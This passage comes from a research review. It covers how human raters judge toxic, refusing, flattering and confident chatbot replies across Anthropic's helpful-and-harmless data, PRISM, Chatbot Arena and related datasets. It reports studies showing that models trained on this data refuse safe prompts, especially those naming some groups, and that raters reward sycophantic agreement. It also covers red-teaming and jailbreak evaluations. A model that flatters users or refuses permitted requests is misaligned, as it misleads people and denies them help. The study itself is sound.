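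Migliarini and colleagues used Detoxify to measure toxicity in Grok's replies. It flagged only 366 replies, or 0.09%, most often for obscene language (150 replies) and never for threats or attacks on people's identity. The strict threshold, 0.9 for most categories, would have excluded milder sneers, and X may have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected them. When the researchers read the flagged replies, they found that toxicity was rarely unprompted and usually followed a request to play a character or a hostile message whose tone Grok copied. When provoked, Grok more often gave a neutral answer and changed the subject.

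These mostly restrained replies drew less approval than people's posts. Excluding the post that started each thread, Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes and 2.55 replies, while people's averaged 54.5 and 4.48. Migliarini and colleagues then compared posts within the same thread and reported that Grok received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. Their regression used the logarithm of each count plus one, so the percentages strictly apply to the count plus one. For posts with few replies, the percentage gap in actual replies is larger. If a person's post would get one reply, the regression estimates a quarter of a reply for Grok's, which is 75% fewer.

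The averages are also misleading because most of Grok's answers get little attention. Bobek and colleagues found that the median answer had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. A few answers in popular threads must account for most of the likes. If a developer treated a missing like as disapproval, at least half of Grok's answers would count as failures, probably including many that satisfied the person who asked.

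Migliarini and colleagues suspect that Grok's neutral tone limits engagement with its posts, since strong emotion and group loyalty help posts spread on social media. This would fit the idea that audiences reward sharper replies, but the comparison is between a chatbot and people, who differ in much more than tone. Readers may not bother to like a machine's post, and may have nothing to add to a factual answer. Comparing Grok's own toxic and civil replies would be more informative, but the study does not do this. Even that comparison would need care, because users had requested many of the toxic replies as jokes, and a like might be for the joke or for the person who thought of asking for it.

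## Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset: toxic replies usually lose

Toxic replies usually lose in the helpful and harmless dataset, which the AI company Anthropic collected for a 2022 paper. By contrast, PRISM participants ranked toxic replies first slightly more often than otherwise similar civil ones, and Chatbot Arena voters often preferred a toxic answer to a refusal. Anthropic's instructions to its raters explain at least part of this difference.

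### Two tasks with different instructions

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there.

In the helpfulness task, workers asked the model for advice or for help with a piece of text, then picked the more helpful and honest reply. They were also told that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. In the harmlessness task, also called red teaming, workers tried to provoke the model into saying something obnoxious, offensive or harmful. They then picked the *more harmful* reply, because Anthropic wanted to see how far a determined user could push its models. The reply labeled "chosen" in the published harmlessness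 data is therefore the less harmful one, which the worker did not pick.

Each red-teaming conversation continued from the worse reply, so conversations tended to become more harmful. Bai and colleagues later concluded that this was a poor way to teach good behavior. Models could learn from the data what to avoid, but after the first turn it contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a hostile user. Some early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers had also tried asking workers to provoke the model and then pick the least harmful reply, but some workers found this confusing and made mistakes.

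The dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The workers were based in the United States, and at one stage about 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. Even so, on a sample of about 320 comparisons, workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

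### How often the toxic reply wins

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) used Perspective to score the replies in about 100,000 pairs from the dataset. The average toxicity score was 0.13 for chosen replies and 0.18 for rejected ones. The score was above 0.5 for 5.7% of chosen replies and 8.6% of rejected ones.

Each pair has one chosen and one rejected reply, so 100,000 pairs would contain about 5,700 highly toxic chosen replies and 8,600 highly toxic rejected ones. About 40% of the highly toxic replies were therefore chosen.

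This does not mean that a toxic reply beat a civil one 40% of the time. If both replies in a pair are highly toxic, one of them has to win, whatever the rater thinks of toxicity. If b is the percentage of pairs in which both replies are highly toxic, the toxic reply's win rate against a reply below the 0.5 threshold is:

(5.7 − b) / (14.3 − 2b)

| Pairs with two highly toxic replies (b) | Only the chosen reply is highly toxic | Only the rejected reply is highly toxic | Win rate of the toxic reply |
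|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 8.6% | 40% |
| 2% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 36% |
| 4% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 27% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 16% |

The published figures do not include b, the share of pairs in which both replies are toxic. If the two replies' toxicity were unrelated, b would be about 0.5%, but it is probably higher because both replies answer the same, often hostile, message. The true win rate for toxic replies is therefore below 40%, perhaps well below. In Chatbot Arena, toxic answers won most of the votes that named a winner, although a different classifier labeled them toxic.

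Li and colleagues did not publish separate figures for the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks. This matters because a toxic reply that loses in the harmlessness data may show only that the worker followed instructions. The same result in the helpfulness data would be better evidence of what people want from an assistant, although those workers also had instructions to favor politeness.

A second check, in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), used Detoxify to score a sample of pairs. Most chosen and rejected texts scored close to zero, but high scores were more common among the rejected ones. The paper shows this only in a plot, so it supports the direction of the Perspective result but not its size.

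They may also have scored whole conversations rather than final replies. The texts they describe averaged about 950 characters, whereas a final reply in this dataset averages about 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words. The two conversations in a pair are identical up to the final reply, so scoring them whole would make the pair look more alike than the two replies are.

Oprea and Bâra also gave reward models the toxicity score as an extra input. The best model's accuracy at predicting the chosen reply rose from 72% to 78%, a bigger gain than it got from reply length, signs of refusal or similarity to the prompt. This gain is surprising if most pairs contain two texts with scores near zero. Polite phrases had almost no correlation with being chosen (−0.007), so the workers do not seem to have rewarded courtesy in itself.

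### What counts as a harmless reply

A chosen reply in the harmlessness data only had to be less harmful than its rival. Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked how good these replies were by reading about 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen conversations and sorting them into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
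- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
- 43.7% were harmful, because the model answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority group.

In one conversation, a user who claimed to be a detective wanted to frame a homeless man for murder. The rejected reply suggested also accusing the man of an earlier killing. The chosen reply asked whether the user had any homeless friends to pick instead. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice" because both of the worker's options were harmful.

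Assigning conversations to these categories takes judgment. When the researchers labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement between annotators was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the share in each category barely changed. A classifier trained on the labels gave a similar breakdown for all the chosen conversations, but it correctly identified only 52% of the acceptable ones.

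Harmful replies, such as calm instructions for a burglary, are also not necessarily toxic in Perspective's sense. The harmlessness data makes up about 27% of the dataset. If the pairs scored with Perspective had the same mix, and every highly toxic chosen reply came from the harmlessness task, those replies would be about 21% of the chosen replies in that task. At least half of the replies the auditors considered harmful must therefore have scored below 0.5.

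The auditors also used software to group the prompts by topic. The helpfulness conversations were often about cooking, history or holidays. The red-teaming prompts involved racist language, theft, drugs, violence, sexual content and requests for private information, but some were innocent questions, such as whether time flows only forward. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpfulness prompts.

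### What training did to toxicity

Li and colleagues trained Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia, an open model family, on their 100,000 pairs. They tested each model before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after a final stage of preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the chosen replies and never sees the rejected ones. For the final stage, they used either DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on a separate reward model.

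The toxicity test used about 1,200 unfinished sentences that tend to elicit toxic continuations. Each model completed every sentence five times, Perspective scored the completions, and the researchers averaged the highest score for each sentence:

expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of (highest score among five completions)

Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell slightly after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible and probably within the margin of error. Li and colleagues found similar results with non-toxic sentences and when they told the models to be rude.

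They suggest that the two stages have opposite effects on toxicity. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate every chosen reply, including the 5.7% that are highly toxic. PPO and DPO then learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected replies, and the rejected one is usually more toxic. This explanation fits how the methods work, but changes this small may be noise. The training clearly had other effects, since the models went from agreeing with less than 40% of stereotypical statements about social groups to agreeing with more than 80%.

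Chehbouni and colleagues found a much larger effect with a different comparison. They trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B with DPO, either on the helpfulness data alone or on the full dataset. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any safety behavior to the dataset. They also measured expected maximum toxicity, but with 25 completions per prompt and a different classifier. On toxic prompts, training on the full dataset rather than the helpfulness data alone lowered GPT-2's score from 0.52 to 0.19. For the other two models, the scores fell from 0.62 to 0.44 and from 0.57 to 0.47.

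The two studies are compatible because they use different baselines. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data can be less toxic than one trained on helpfulness data alone, even if it is about as toxic as it was before this training. *Constitutional AI* (2022) also reports that Anthropic's model trained on both kinds of data was significantly more harmless than the one trained only for helpfulness.

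A model can also lower its toxicity score by failing to answer. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs in the audit's safety tests, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness data alone. Many of these outputs said only that the model did not understand the question. Since 44.5% of the chosen harmlessness replies were failures of this kind, the model may have learned to imitate them.

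### Tracing toxicity to individual pairs

To find out which pairs had changed the models, Li and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had more weight. Retraining a model without each example in turn would be far too expensive. The basic formula is:

influence of z on z′ = −∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is a test example, and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and H describes how the training loss curves around its current value. If the gradients for z and z′ point in similar directions after adjusting for curvature, training more on z should reduce the error on z′. For the test examples, the researchers paired what a model wrote before a training stage with what it wrote afterwards. They then approximated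 the formula, reversed its sign and scaled the results to between −1 and 1. A positive score means a training pair pushed the model toward the change they observed.

The two largest models' average scores for toxicity ranged from −0.009 to 0.028, while the highest average for leaking private information was 0.124. Li and colleagues say that a low average usually means that a few examples caused most of the change. They suggest that developers could find and remove such examples, and illustrate this with hand-picked pairs. In the toxicity example, a user asks for bad words to say, and the chosen reply appears to be a list of them, which could raise a toxicity score without insulting anyone.

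These results are only suggestive. The change in toxicity that the method is used to explain may be noise, and the method's usual justification requires a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl. Li and colleagues call their losses convex, but they are convex only in the models' outputs, not in the billions of parameters that training adjusts. A better test would be to remove the highest-scoring pairs, retrain the model and measure its toxicity again.

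### Refusals and demographic groups

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained each model on a third version of the dataset, which left out every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested all the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, some of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe prompts. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

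| Prompts refused | Helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, safe prompts | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2, unsafe prompts | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia, safe prompts | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia, unsafe prompts | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT, safe prompts | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT, unsafe prompts | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset made the models refuse many unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. How often they refused safe requests depended heavily on which group the prompt mentioned. When the researchers inserted each of the 50 terms into the same 25 safe prompts, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the time when the prompt mentioned African Americans and 88% when it mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The last two terms are more common in the helpfulness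 data.

Refusal rates fell for almost every identity term when the training data excluded prompts containing such terms. This supports the auditors' view that the models had learned to associate some groups with harmful requests. The filter removed only about 4% of the training pairs, but removing a random 4% for comparison would have shown how much of the fall came from the identity terms themselves. A model that politely refuses harmless questions about one group treats its members worse than others, but toxicity scores can miss this because the refusals may score close to zero.

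### Why the results differ from PRISM

The strongest evidence that instructions affected raters' choices is that 44.5% of the chosen replies in the harmlessness data were nonsense or otherwise failed to answer. Raters who wanted useful replies would rarely prefer these, since Chatbot Arena voters rarely chose even a clear refusal. But raters who had to identify the more harmful reply would often pick the other one, leaving the non-answer as the winner.

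Bai and colleagues also found that reward models trained mainly on one task did much worse than chance on the other. The reply preferred for helpfulness must therefore often differ from the one preferred for harmlessness. The two tasks had different prompts as well as different instructions, so this result does not isolate the effect of the instructions. Researchers could isolate it by giving the same pairs of replies to two randomly assigned groups of raters, one with Anthropic's instructions and one with none, as in PRISM.

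The subjects also differ from PRISM's. Many red-teaming prompts asked for help with a crime or for offensive language, while PRISM's controversial conversations covered disputes such as abortion, where a user may want a reply that takes their side. Toxicity figures for each of the two Anthropic tasks would be useful, but they could not separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the instructions, because the tasks differ in both.

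There is even less evidence about the raters. A small group of American crowdworkers produced most of Anthropic's data, while PRISM had far more participants, from many more countries. The published Anthropic data contains only the chosen and rejected conversations, so nobody can use it to check whether some workers tolerated toxicity more than others.

The source of the candidate replies could also matter. Most of Anthropic's came from versions of one large model, whereas PRISM's opening replies came from different models. Two versions of one model may often both give toxic replies, leaving raters fewer direct choices between a toxic reply and a civil one. Counting the pairs in which both replies are toxic would show how common this is, but not how the same raters would have judged more varied replies.

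Different methods of analysis may explain part of the contrast. PRISM's first-place result is for replies with the same scores for reasoning, respect and other qualities, while the Anthropic figures are simple averages. If toxic replies tend to be worse in other ways, they could lose more often overall and still have a slight advantage over equally well-reasoned civil replies. Comparing the unadjusted average toxicity of first-placed and lower-placed replies in PRISM would show whether the two datasets disagree.

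## Which explanations fit the cases

When one reply in a PRISM pair is noticeably more offensive than the other, people usually prefer the less offensive one, as in Anthropic's data. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare pairs of replies from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs judged by expert and non-expert annotators. For each of 40 traits, Gemini labeled which reply showed more of the trait, or labeled the trait as not applicable. The researchers then measured how often people had preferred the reply that showed more of it.

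They report the results as kappas (κ). Chance agreement here is 50%, so a kappa converts easily into a win rate:

win rate = (1 + κ) / 2

| The reply that… | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more offensive | 29% | 87% | 15% |
| refuses to answer | 34% | 13% | 59% |
| agrees more with the user | 56% | 66% | 52% |
| makes more confident statements | 61% | 62% | 65% |
| uses more humor | 42% | 69% | 73% |

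The figures for offensive replies come from few comparisons, 70 out of 10,000 in Arena and about 2% of the pairs in PRISM. The 95% interval for the Arena figure is about 77% to 93%. Two of the researchers checked Gemini's judgments of ten traits against their own, but offensiveness was not one of the ten.

The PRISM figure does not contradict the first-place advantage that Kyrychenko and colleagues found, because their regression adjusts for other qualities and mostly reflects small differences between mild replies. Findeis and colleagues adjusted for nothing and counted only differences that Gemini detected. An explanation therefore has to cover both why plainly offensive replies win in Arena and why slightly more toxic replies in PRISM rank first more often than otherwise similar ones but get lower scores.

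### The other reply refused

A rater who wants a task done may pick the only reply that does it, however rude it is. If this explains why raters sometimes prefer toxic replies, that preference should be most common where people often face refusals and dislike them, and should disappear when both replies do the task.

The three datasets above follow this pattern. Refusals did worst in Arena, where offensive replies did best. In MultiPref, refusals won slightly more than half the time and offensive replies rarely won. MultiPref's annotators judged replies to prompts that other people had written, so they had less reason to want the answers. But three datasets are too few to establish the link, and they differ in many other ways.

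People also dislike refusals of harmless requests. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the outputs, and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, including factual mistakes. Harmful or offensive content appeared in under 1% of outputs, too rarely to show how much raters minded it.

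In PRISM, refusals could explain both halves of the result, because a toxic reply can beat a refusal and still get a low score. But a model refused in only 9% of conversations. Gemini labeled 16% of pairs as differing in refusal, probably because it also counted evasive replies. The refusing reply lost about two thirds of those pairs, yet offensive replies usually lost in PRISM too. Raters' dislike of refusals is therefore not enough to make offensive replies win unless the other reply is a refusal, which probably happens less often in a discussion of abortion than after a request for an obscene joke.

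Even in Arena, refusals are only part of the explanation, because voters also disfavored answers that avoided sexual content without explicitly refusing.

### The reply took the user's side

A user may prefer a toxic reply because it attacks something they dislike. The same user would probably resent an attack on their own side, so reactions to toxic replies would be divided, which could produce both of PRISM's results.

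Raters seem to reward agreement. In an earlier study of Arena votes, voters favored support for the user's stance more than any other property. Findeis and colleagues also found that Arena voters preferred the more agreeable reply about two thirds of the time. Replies that agreed with a factually wrong user still won about 65% of the time in Arena, but only 46% in PRISM and 32% in MultiPref.

In the PRISM regressions, a rise of 0.1 in a reply's affinity score was associated with participants' ratings about 3% higher in controversial conversations. Perspective defines affinity as referring to shared interests, motivations or outlooks. A rise of 0.1 in respect, which includes acknowledging the validity of another person, was associated with ratings about 4% lower. Neither association was clear in unguided conversations. Participants with a stake in a dispute may have liked replies that shared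 their outlook and disliked ones that gave credit to their opponents. But respectful wording is also typical of polite evasions, which participants disliked for other reasons.

The regressions already adjust for affinity and respect, so these scores cannot themselves explain the toxicity result. Perspective has no score for whose side a reply takes, so side-taking could still contribute. If it did, participants who wanted AI to reflect their values might mind toxicity less. The estimate is in that direction (0.202), but its error (0.243) is larger.

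Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* provides evidence from many more people about a related behavior, flattery. Participants talk to two unnamed chatbots about whatever they like, then choose an overall winner. By June 2026, 23,707 people in the UK and US had taken part, casting 50,769 votes that named a winner. A language model scored the conversations for traits such as sycophancy (flattery and unfounded praise) and how well the chatbot achieved the user's goal.

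A model's odds of winning were 1.33 times as high for each standard deviation by which it was more sycophantic than its opponent. Adjusting for each model's overall strength reduced that ratio to 1.12. At the adjusted ratio, a model one standard deviation more sycophantic than its opponent would win about 53% of otherwise even contests. The same advantage in achieving the user's goal would raise its win rate to about 56%. Prolific says weak models that happen to be sycophantic inflated the first ratio, but such models would lower it, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

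Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that their judgments are sound. Its report that wins based on substance outnumbered wins based on length or flattery by about 2.5 to 1 fits that interest. The finding that raters reward flattery runs against it. But a chatbot can flatter users without taking their side, for instance by praising a question about immigration without sharing the user's view.

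Side-taking also doesn't explain why raters would prefer a toxic reply to a civil one that agrees with the user just as much. It explains why toxic replies won only if civil replies tended to hedge while toxic ones took a position. That is plausible for models trained to stay neutral, but neither Kyrychenko and colleagues nor the Arena study of stance reported whether toxic replies sided with the user more often.

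### The reply sounded sure of itself

Raters could prefer a toxic reply because it sounds confident, if rude replies tend to sound more certain than polite ones and raters treat certainty as a sign of quality.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested how an assertive tone affects judgments. They gave five models the same kinds of everyday tasks, with a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the quality of the 1,500 outputs, marked the errors in them, and rated how assertive and complex they were.

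Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Outputs written under the cautious instruction got the lowest quality ratings. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, especially in assertive outputs. In the cautious outputs, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than usual, although the researchers found fewer.

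Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When one model was asked under this instruction how to make sloe gin, it said it didn't know much about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who gave this a low score may have objected to the missing recipe rather than the lack of confidence. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when they compared error rates. They also note that the causation behind the correlation between assertiveness and quality could run in either direction, because people may perceive a good answer as more assertive.

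Later data from newer models show a similar preference. In the three datasets that Findeis and colleagues examined, the more confident reply won between 61% and 65% of the time. In HUMAINE, replies whose confidence better matched the evidence did slightly worse. The odds ratio was 0.91 per standard deviation, which would lower a reply's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 48%. Confidence is hard to label, though. The two researchers who checked Gemini's work agreed only 67% of the time on which reply was more confident.

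None of these studies tested whether confidence makes rudeness more acceptable, and a reply can be assertive without insulting anyone. PRISM's participants disliked dogmatic replies and rewarded nuance, so they may have wanted confidence about facts but balance on disputed questions. Confidence also doesn't explain why toxic replies got lower scores, since more assertive outputs generally got higher ones.

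### The reply was entertaining

PRISM suggests that some participants may have favored an offensive model because it was more interesting to talk to. If so, raters should prefer toxic replies most when they use chatbots for amusement. Raters should also disagree about these replies, because people find different things funny.

Most of the evidence that harmful jokes seem funnier comes from models scoring jokes written by other models. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 neutral joke openings from Reddit and prompted six open models for five punchlines each. A model trained to predict how well a joke would do on Reddit scored the punchlines for humor, and a language model sorted them by toxicity. The researchers kept the highest-scoring punchline for each opening. The average humor score was 0.844 for non-toxic jokes, 0.863 for mildly toxic ones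 and 0.900 for severely toxic ones, a rise of about 7% from non-toxic to severely toxic.

The human judgments come from a different task, in which people had already marked which satirical headlines written by language models were funny. Stereotypes appeared up to 10% more often in the headlines marked as funny. In the other task, a language model judged the jokes, and harmful ones appeared 11% to 28% more often among those it marked as funny. The association seems weaker among people, although the difference in tasks makes the figures hard to compare.

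Dogra and colleagues argue that stereotypes probably cause the higher humor scores, because the models wrote several punchlines for the same opening. But they kept only the best punchline for each opening, so the averages compare jokes with different openings. They also acknowledge that the scoring model may have learned the tastes of Reddit users. More importantly, the models were told to be funny, and a stereotype that improves a joke may not improve a serious answer about abortion.

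Users of companion chatbots sometimes enjoy transgressive replies. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied more than 30,000 conversations that users had shared on Reddit. They write, citing earlier research, that transgressive exchanges often become entertainment in these communities, which encourages people to test the chatbots' limits. But this describes what users share with one another, and they probably choose screenshots that will amuse or shock, so it does not show that they would prefer a transgressive reply to a civil one.

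Humor helped replies win in Arena and MultiPref. Humorous replies won only 42% of the time in PRISM, but that figure comes from about 1% of the pairs and could easily be due to chance. MultiPref's annotators liked humor at least as much as Arena's voters did, yet preferred the less offensive reply 85% of the time, so people can like humor without liking offensive jokes. Similarly, selecting replies for joy in the BlenderBot experiment made controversial replies less common.

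Prolific found that more engaging models won more often, with an odds ratio of 1.23 after adjusting for model strength and how well the models achieved the user's goal. Any lively, attentive conversation counts as engaging, so this finding is only weak evidence about rude remarks. The entertainment explanation fits Arena, where people can ask for offensive jokes, better than PRISM.

### The user had been hostile first

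People may accept a rude reply more readily if the other person was rude first. In PRISM, users lowered their scores for toxic replies less when their own opening messages were more toxic, although most still scored toxic replies lower.

A chatbot could respond to a hostile user by insulting them in return or by joining their attack on someone else, such as the council in the parking example. Joining in is a form of taking the user's side. Only an insult aimed at the user would test whether people accept hostility they provoked, and Perspective's scores don't distinguish between these two kinds of reply.

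Evidence from news comments suggests that context can make provoked replies look worse. Yue and Vance calculated how much more often toxic comments drew toxic replies than non-toxic comments did. The ratio was 2.39 when raters judged each comment on its own, and up to 3.36 when raters could see the preceding comment. If provocation excused rudeness, raters who saw the preceding comment should have marked fewer replies to toxic comments as toxic, and the ratio should have fallen.

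This evidence has several limits. The ratio could also rise if seeing a civil comment made the replies to it look more innocent. The raters who saw the context judged far fewer comments, about 9,900 replies. They were also bystanders, whereas a PRISM participant judged replies to their own message. Finally, someone can recognise that a reply is rude and still think the other person deserved it.

The language models that Yue and Vance tested showed the opposite pattern. For every model, the link between toxic comments and toxic replies was weaker when the input included the preceding comment. An AI judge may therefore treat provoked rudeness differently than human raters do, which matters if a developer uses the judge to label preference data.

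Direct evidence from chatbot replies is scarce. In each dataset, Gemini identified one reply as reinforcing the user's anger more than the other in at most about 1% of pairs, too few to show whether people preferred that reply. Clearly hostile messages were also rare in PRISM. Milder hostility was probably more common, but provocation would have to be widespread to explain a first-place advantage across the whole dataset.

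### The classifier reacted to the subject

Some of the winning replies may have been frank rather than rude, and may have scored higher for toxicity only because Perspective is sensitive to words for social groups, as Diaconescu and colleagues warned. If so, the first-place advantage should disappear when a judge looks for offensiveness rather than particular words.

The Gemini results fit this prediction, since the more offensive reply lost about 71% of the time in PRISM. But the two analyses also differ in their statistical adjustments and in which pairs they count, so a fair comparison would put Gemini's judgments into the same regression as Perspective's scores. Both teams have published their data, so researchers could do this even after Perspective shuts down.

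Automatic judges can disagree greatly about the same text. In the joke study, a dedicated toxicity classifier marked 70.9% of the ordinary jokes as toxic, while a language model marked only 34.6%. Language models are not necessarily better judges. All seven that Yue and Vance tested shared Haiku's bias against the word "you" on news comments. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". Haiku did not show this bias on chatbot dialogues.

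The classifier's sensitivity to vocabulary does not explain every case. In Anthropic's data, raters usually preferred the reply that Perspective scored as less toxic, although many of the prompts concerned sensitive subjects. In PRISM, participants gave lower ratings to replies that Perspective scored as more toxic. If those replies had been frank ones that participants liked, their ratings should have been higher. The two PRISM results could still be compatible if frank replies were most common in heated conversations where participants rated every reply poorly. On Reddit, crowdworkers rather than a classifier decided which comments were offensive, so classifier error cannot explain why those comments drew more agreement.

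### What the explanations rest on

Only some of these explanations come from researchers who analysed the datasets. *EvalTree* points to refusals in Arena, as do Movva and colleagues, and PRISM's creators suggested that entertainment may play a role. Kyrychenko and colleagues proposed no mechanism for their first-place result. The explanations based on side-taking, confidence, provocation and classifier error are inferred from related findings, as is the use of refusals to explain PRISM.

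A convincing explanation of people's choices can still be wrong. Prolific showed a language model which replies people had chosen and asked it to explain why. Prolific then turned the explanations into measurable features, such as whether a reply committed to a recommendation, and rescored the conversations without revealing which replies people had chosen. The new features made predictions of people's choices 1.4 percentage points less accurate.

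No study found so far varies the tone of a reply while holding its content fixed in a controversial conversation. Hosking and colleagues come closest, but they used uncontroversial tasks, and their instructions changed the content as well as the tone. The table shows how well each explanation fits the available evidence, but not how much it contributes to people's choices.

| Explanation | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | Reddit and BlenderBot | Anthropic's data |
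|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other reply refused | Could explain both results, but refusals were uncommon | Strong support, though not the only cause | Does not apply to Reddit users | Not tested separately from the instructions |
| It took the user's side | Could explain both results | Voters rewarded agreement | Offensive comments drew more agreement | Not tested |
| It sounded sure of itself | Could explain first places, but not lower scores | Confident replies won more often | Not tested | Not tested |
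| It was entertaining | No clear benefit from humor | Humor helped | Replies selected for joy were less often controversial | Not tested |
| The user was hostile first | Hostile users penalised toxicity less | Not tested | Not tested | Toxic replies usually lost despite many hostile prompts, but raters had instructions |
| The classifier reacted to the subject | Could explain first places; lower scores are harder to explain | Plausible, since the classifier also flags polite sexual or illicit text | Cannot explain the Reddit labels, which came from people | Replies with higher toxicity scores usually lost |

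## Filtering, relabelling and training on contested preference data

Preference data rarely shows which of these explanations applies to a given choice. When a rater prefers a toxic reply, developers therefore have to decide what to do with it without knowing why the rater chose it, and often without knowing who the rater was.

### One reward for two groups of raters

Suppose that two groups of people vote on the sharp and hedging replies about parking charges. The first group picks the sharp reply 80% of the time, and the second picks it 30% of the time. The data does not record who belongs to which group, so the reward model learns from the pooled votes. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the reward gap that fits a share p of votes for the sharp reply:

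r(sharp) − r(hedging) = log( p / (1 − p) )

| Votes used in training | Share for the sharp reply | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| First group only | 80% | +1.39 |
| Second group only | 30% | −0.85 |
| Pooled, 30% from the first group | 45% | −0.20 |
| Pooled, 60% from the first group | 60% | +0.41 |

Neither pooled value describes either group. The pooled value changes sign when the first group supplies 40% of the votes, so a comparison site's result could reverse because the site attracted different visitors, even if nobody's opinion changed.

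Some developers have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority choice, which makes the raters look more united than they are. If five raters drawn from the 60% pool judge each pair, the majority picks the sharp reply 68% of the time, and the learned gap rises from +0.41 to +0.77.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for a fact that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. One example is a rater's group membership. Another is the instructions raters were given, if a developer merges Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without saying which task each pair came from. Movva and colleagues warn of a similar effect from mixing Arena and Anthropic data, which contradict each other because Arena voters punish refusals while Anthropic's raters favored deflecting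 unethical requests.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited votes on randomly drawn pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by their average win rate against all the alternatives, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. A reply's rank therefore depends on which other replies raters saw. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a civil answer to a toxic one. Suppose also that 95% prefer the toxic answer to a refusal, but only 70% prefer the civil answer to a refusal, because some find it bland. The toxic answer's average win rate is 67.5% and the civil answer's is 65%, so the reward model ranks the toxic answer higher even though most raters prefer the civil one.

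Pooled choices also don't record how strongly people feel. If 60% of raters score a toxic reply 75 and a civil one 70, while the rest score them 10 and 70, the toxic reply wins most votes even though it averages 49 and the civil reply averages 70. A model trained to predict scores would rank the civil reply first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from choices alone, however many choices it has.

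### Reward models that represent disagreement

One remedy, distributional preference learning, keeps all the votes but trains the reward model to predict a range of possible rewards for each reply instead of a single number. A reply that people either love or hate should get a wide range.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data without giving the model labels for which task each pair came from. The text itself accounted for 0.89 of the variation in reward in the helpfulness data, 0.77 in the harmlessness data and 0.53 in the two combined, so the method did detect that raters in the combined data were following different criteria.

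They then ranked replies by a near-worst case, the reward that a reply would fall below only 1% of the time. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply to a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The better of two versions that used the cautious ranking did so for 13.4%. It predicted which reply raters found more helpful with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

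The same rule would probably penalise toxic replies that some raters hate, though this experiment did not test them separately. It would also penalise a frank answer that a minority disliked, however much everyone else valued it.

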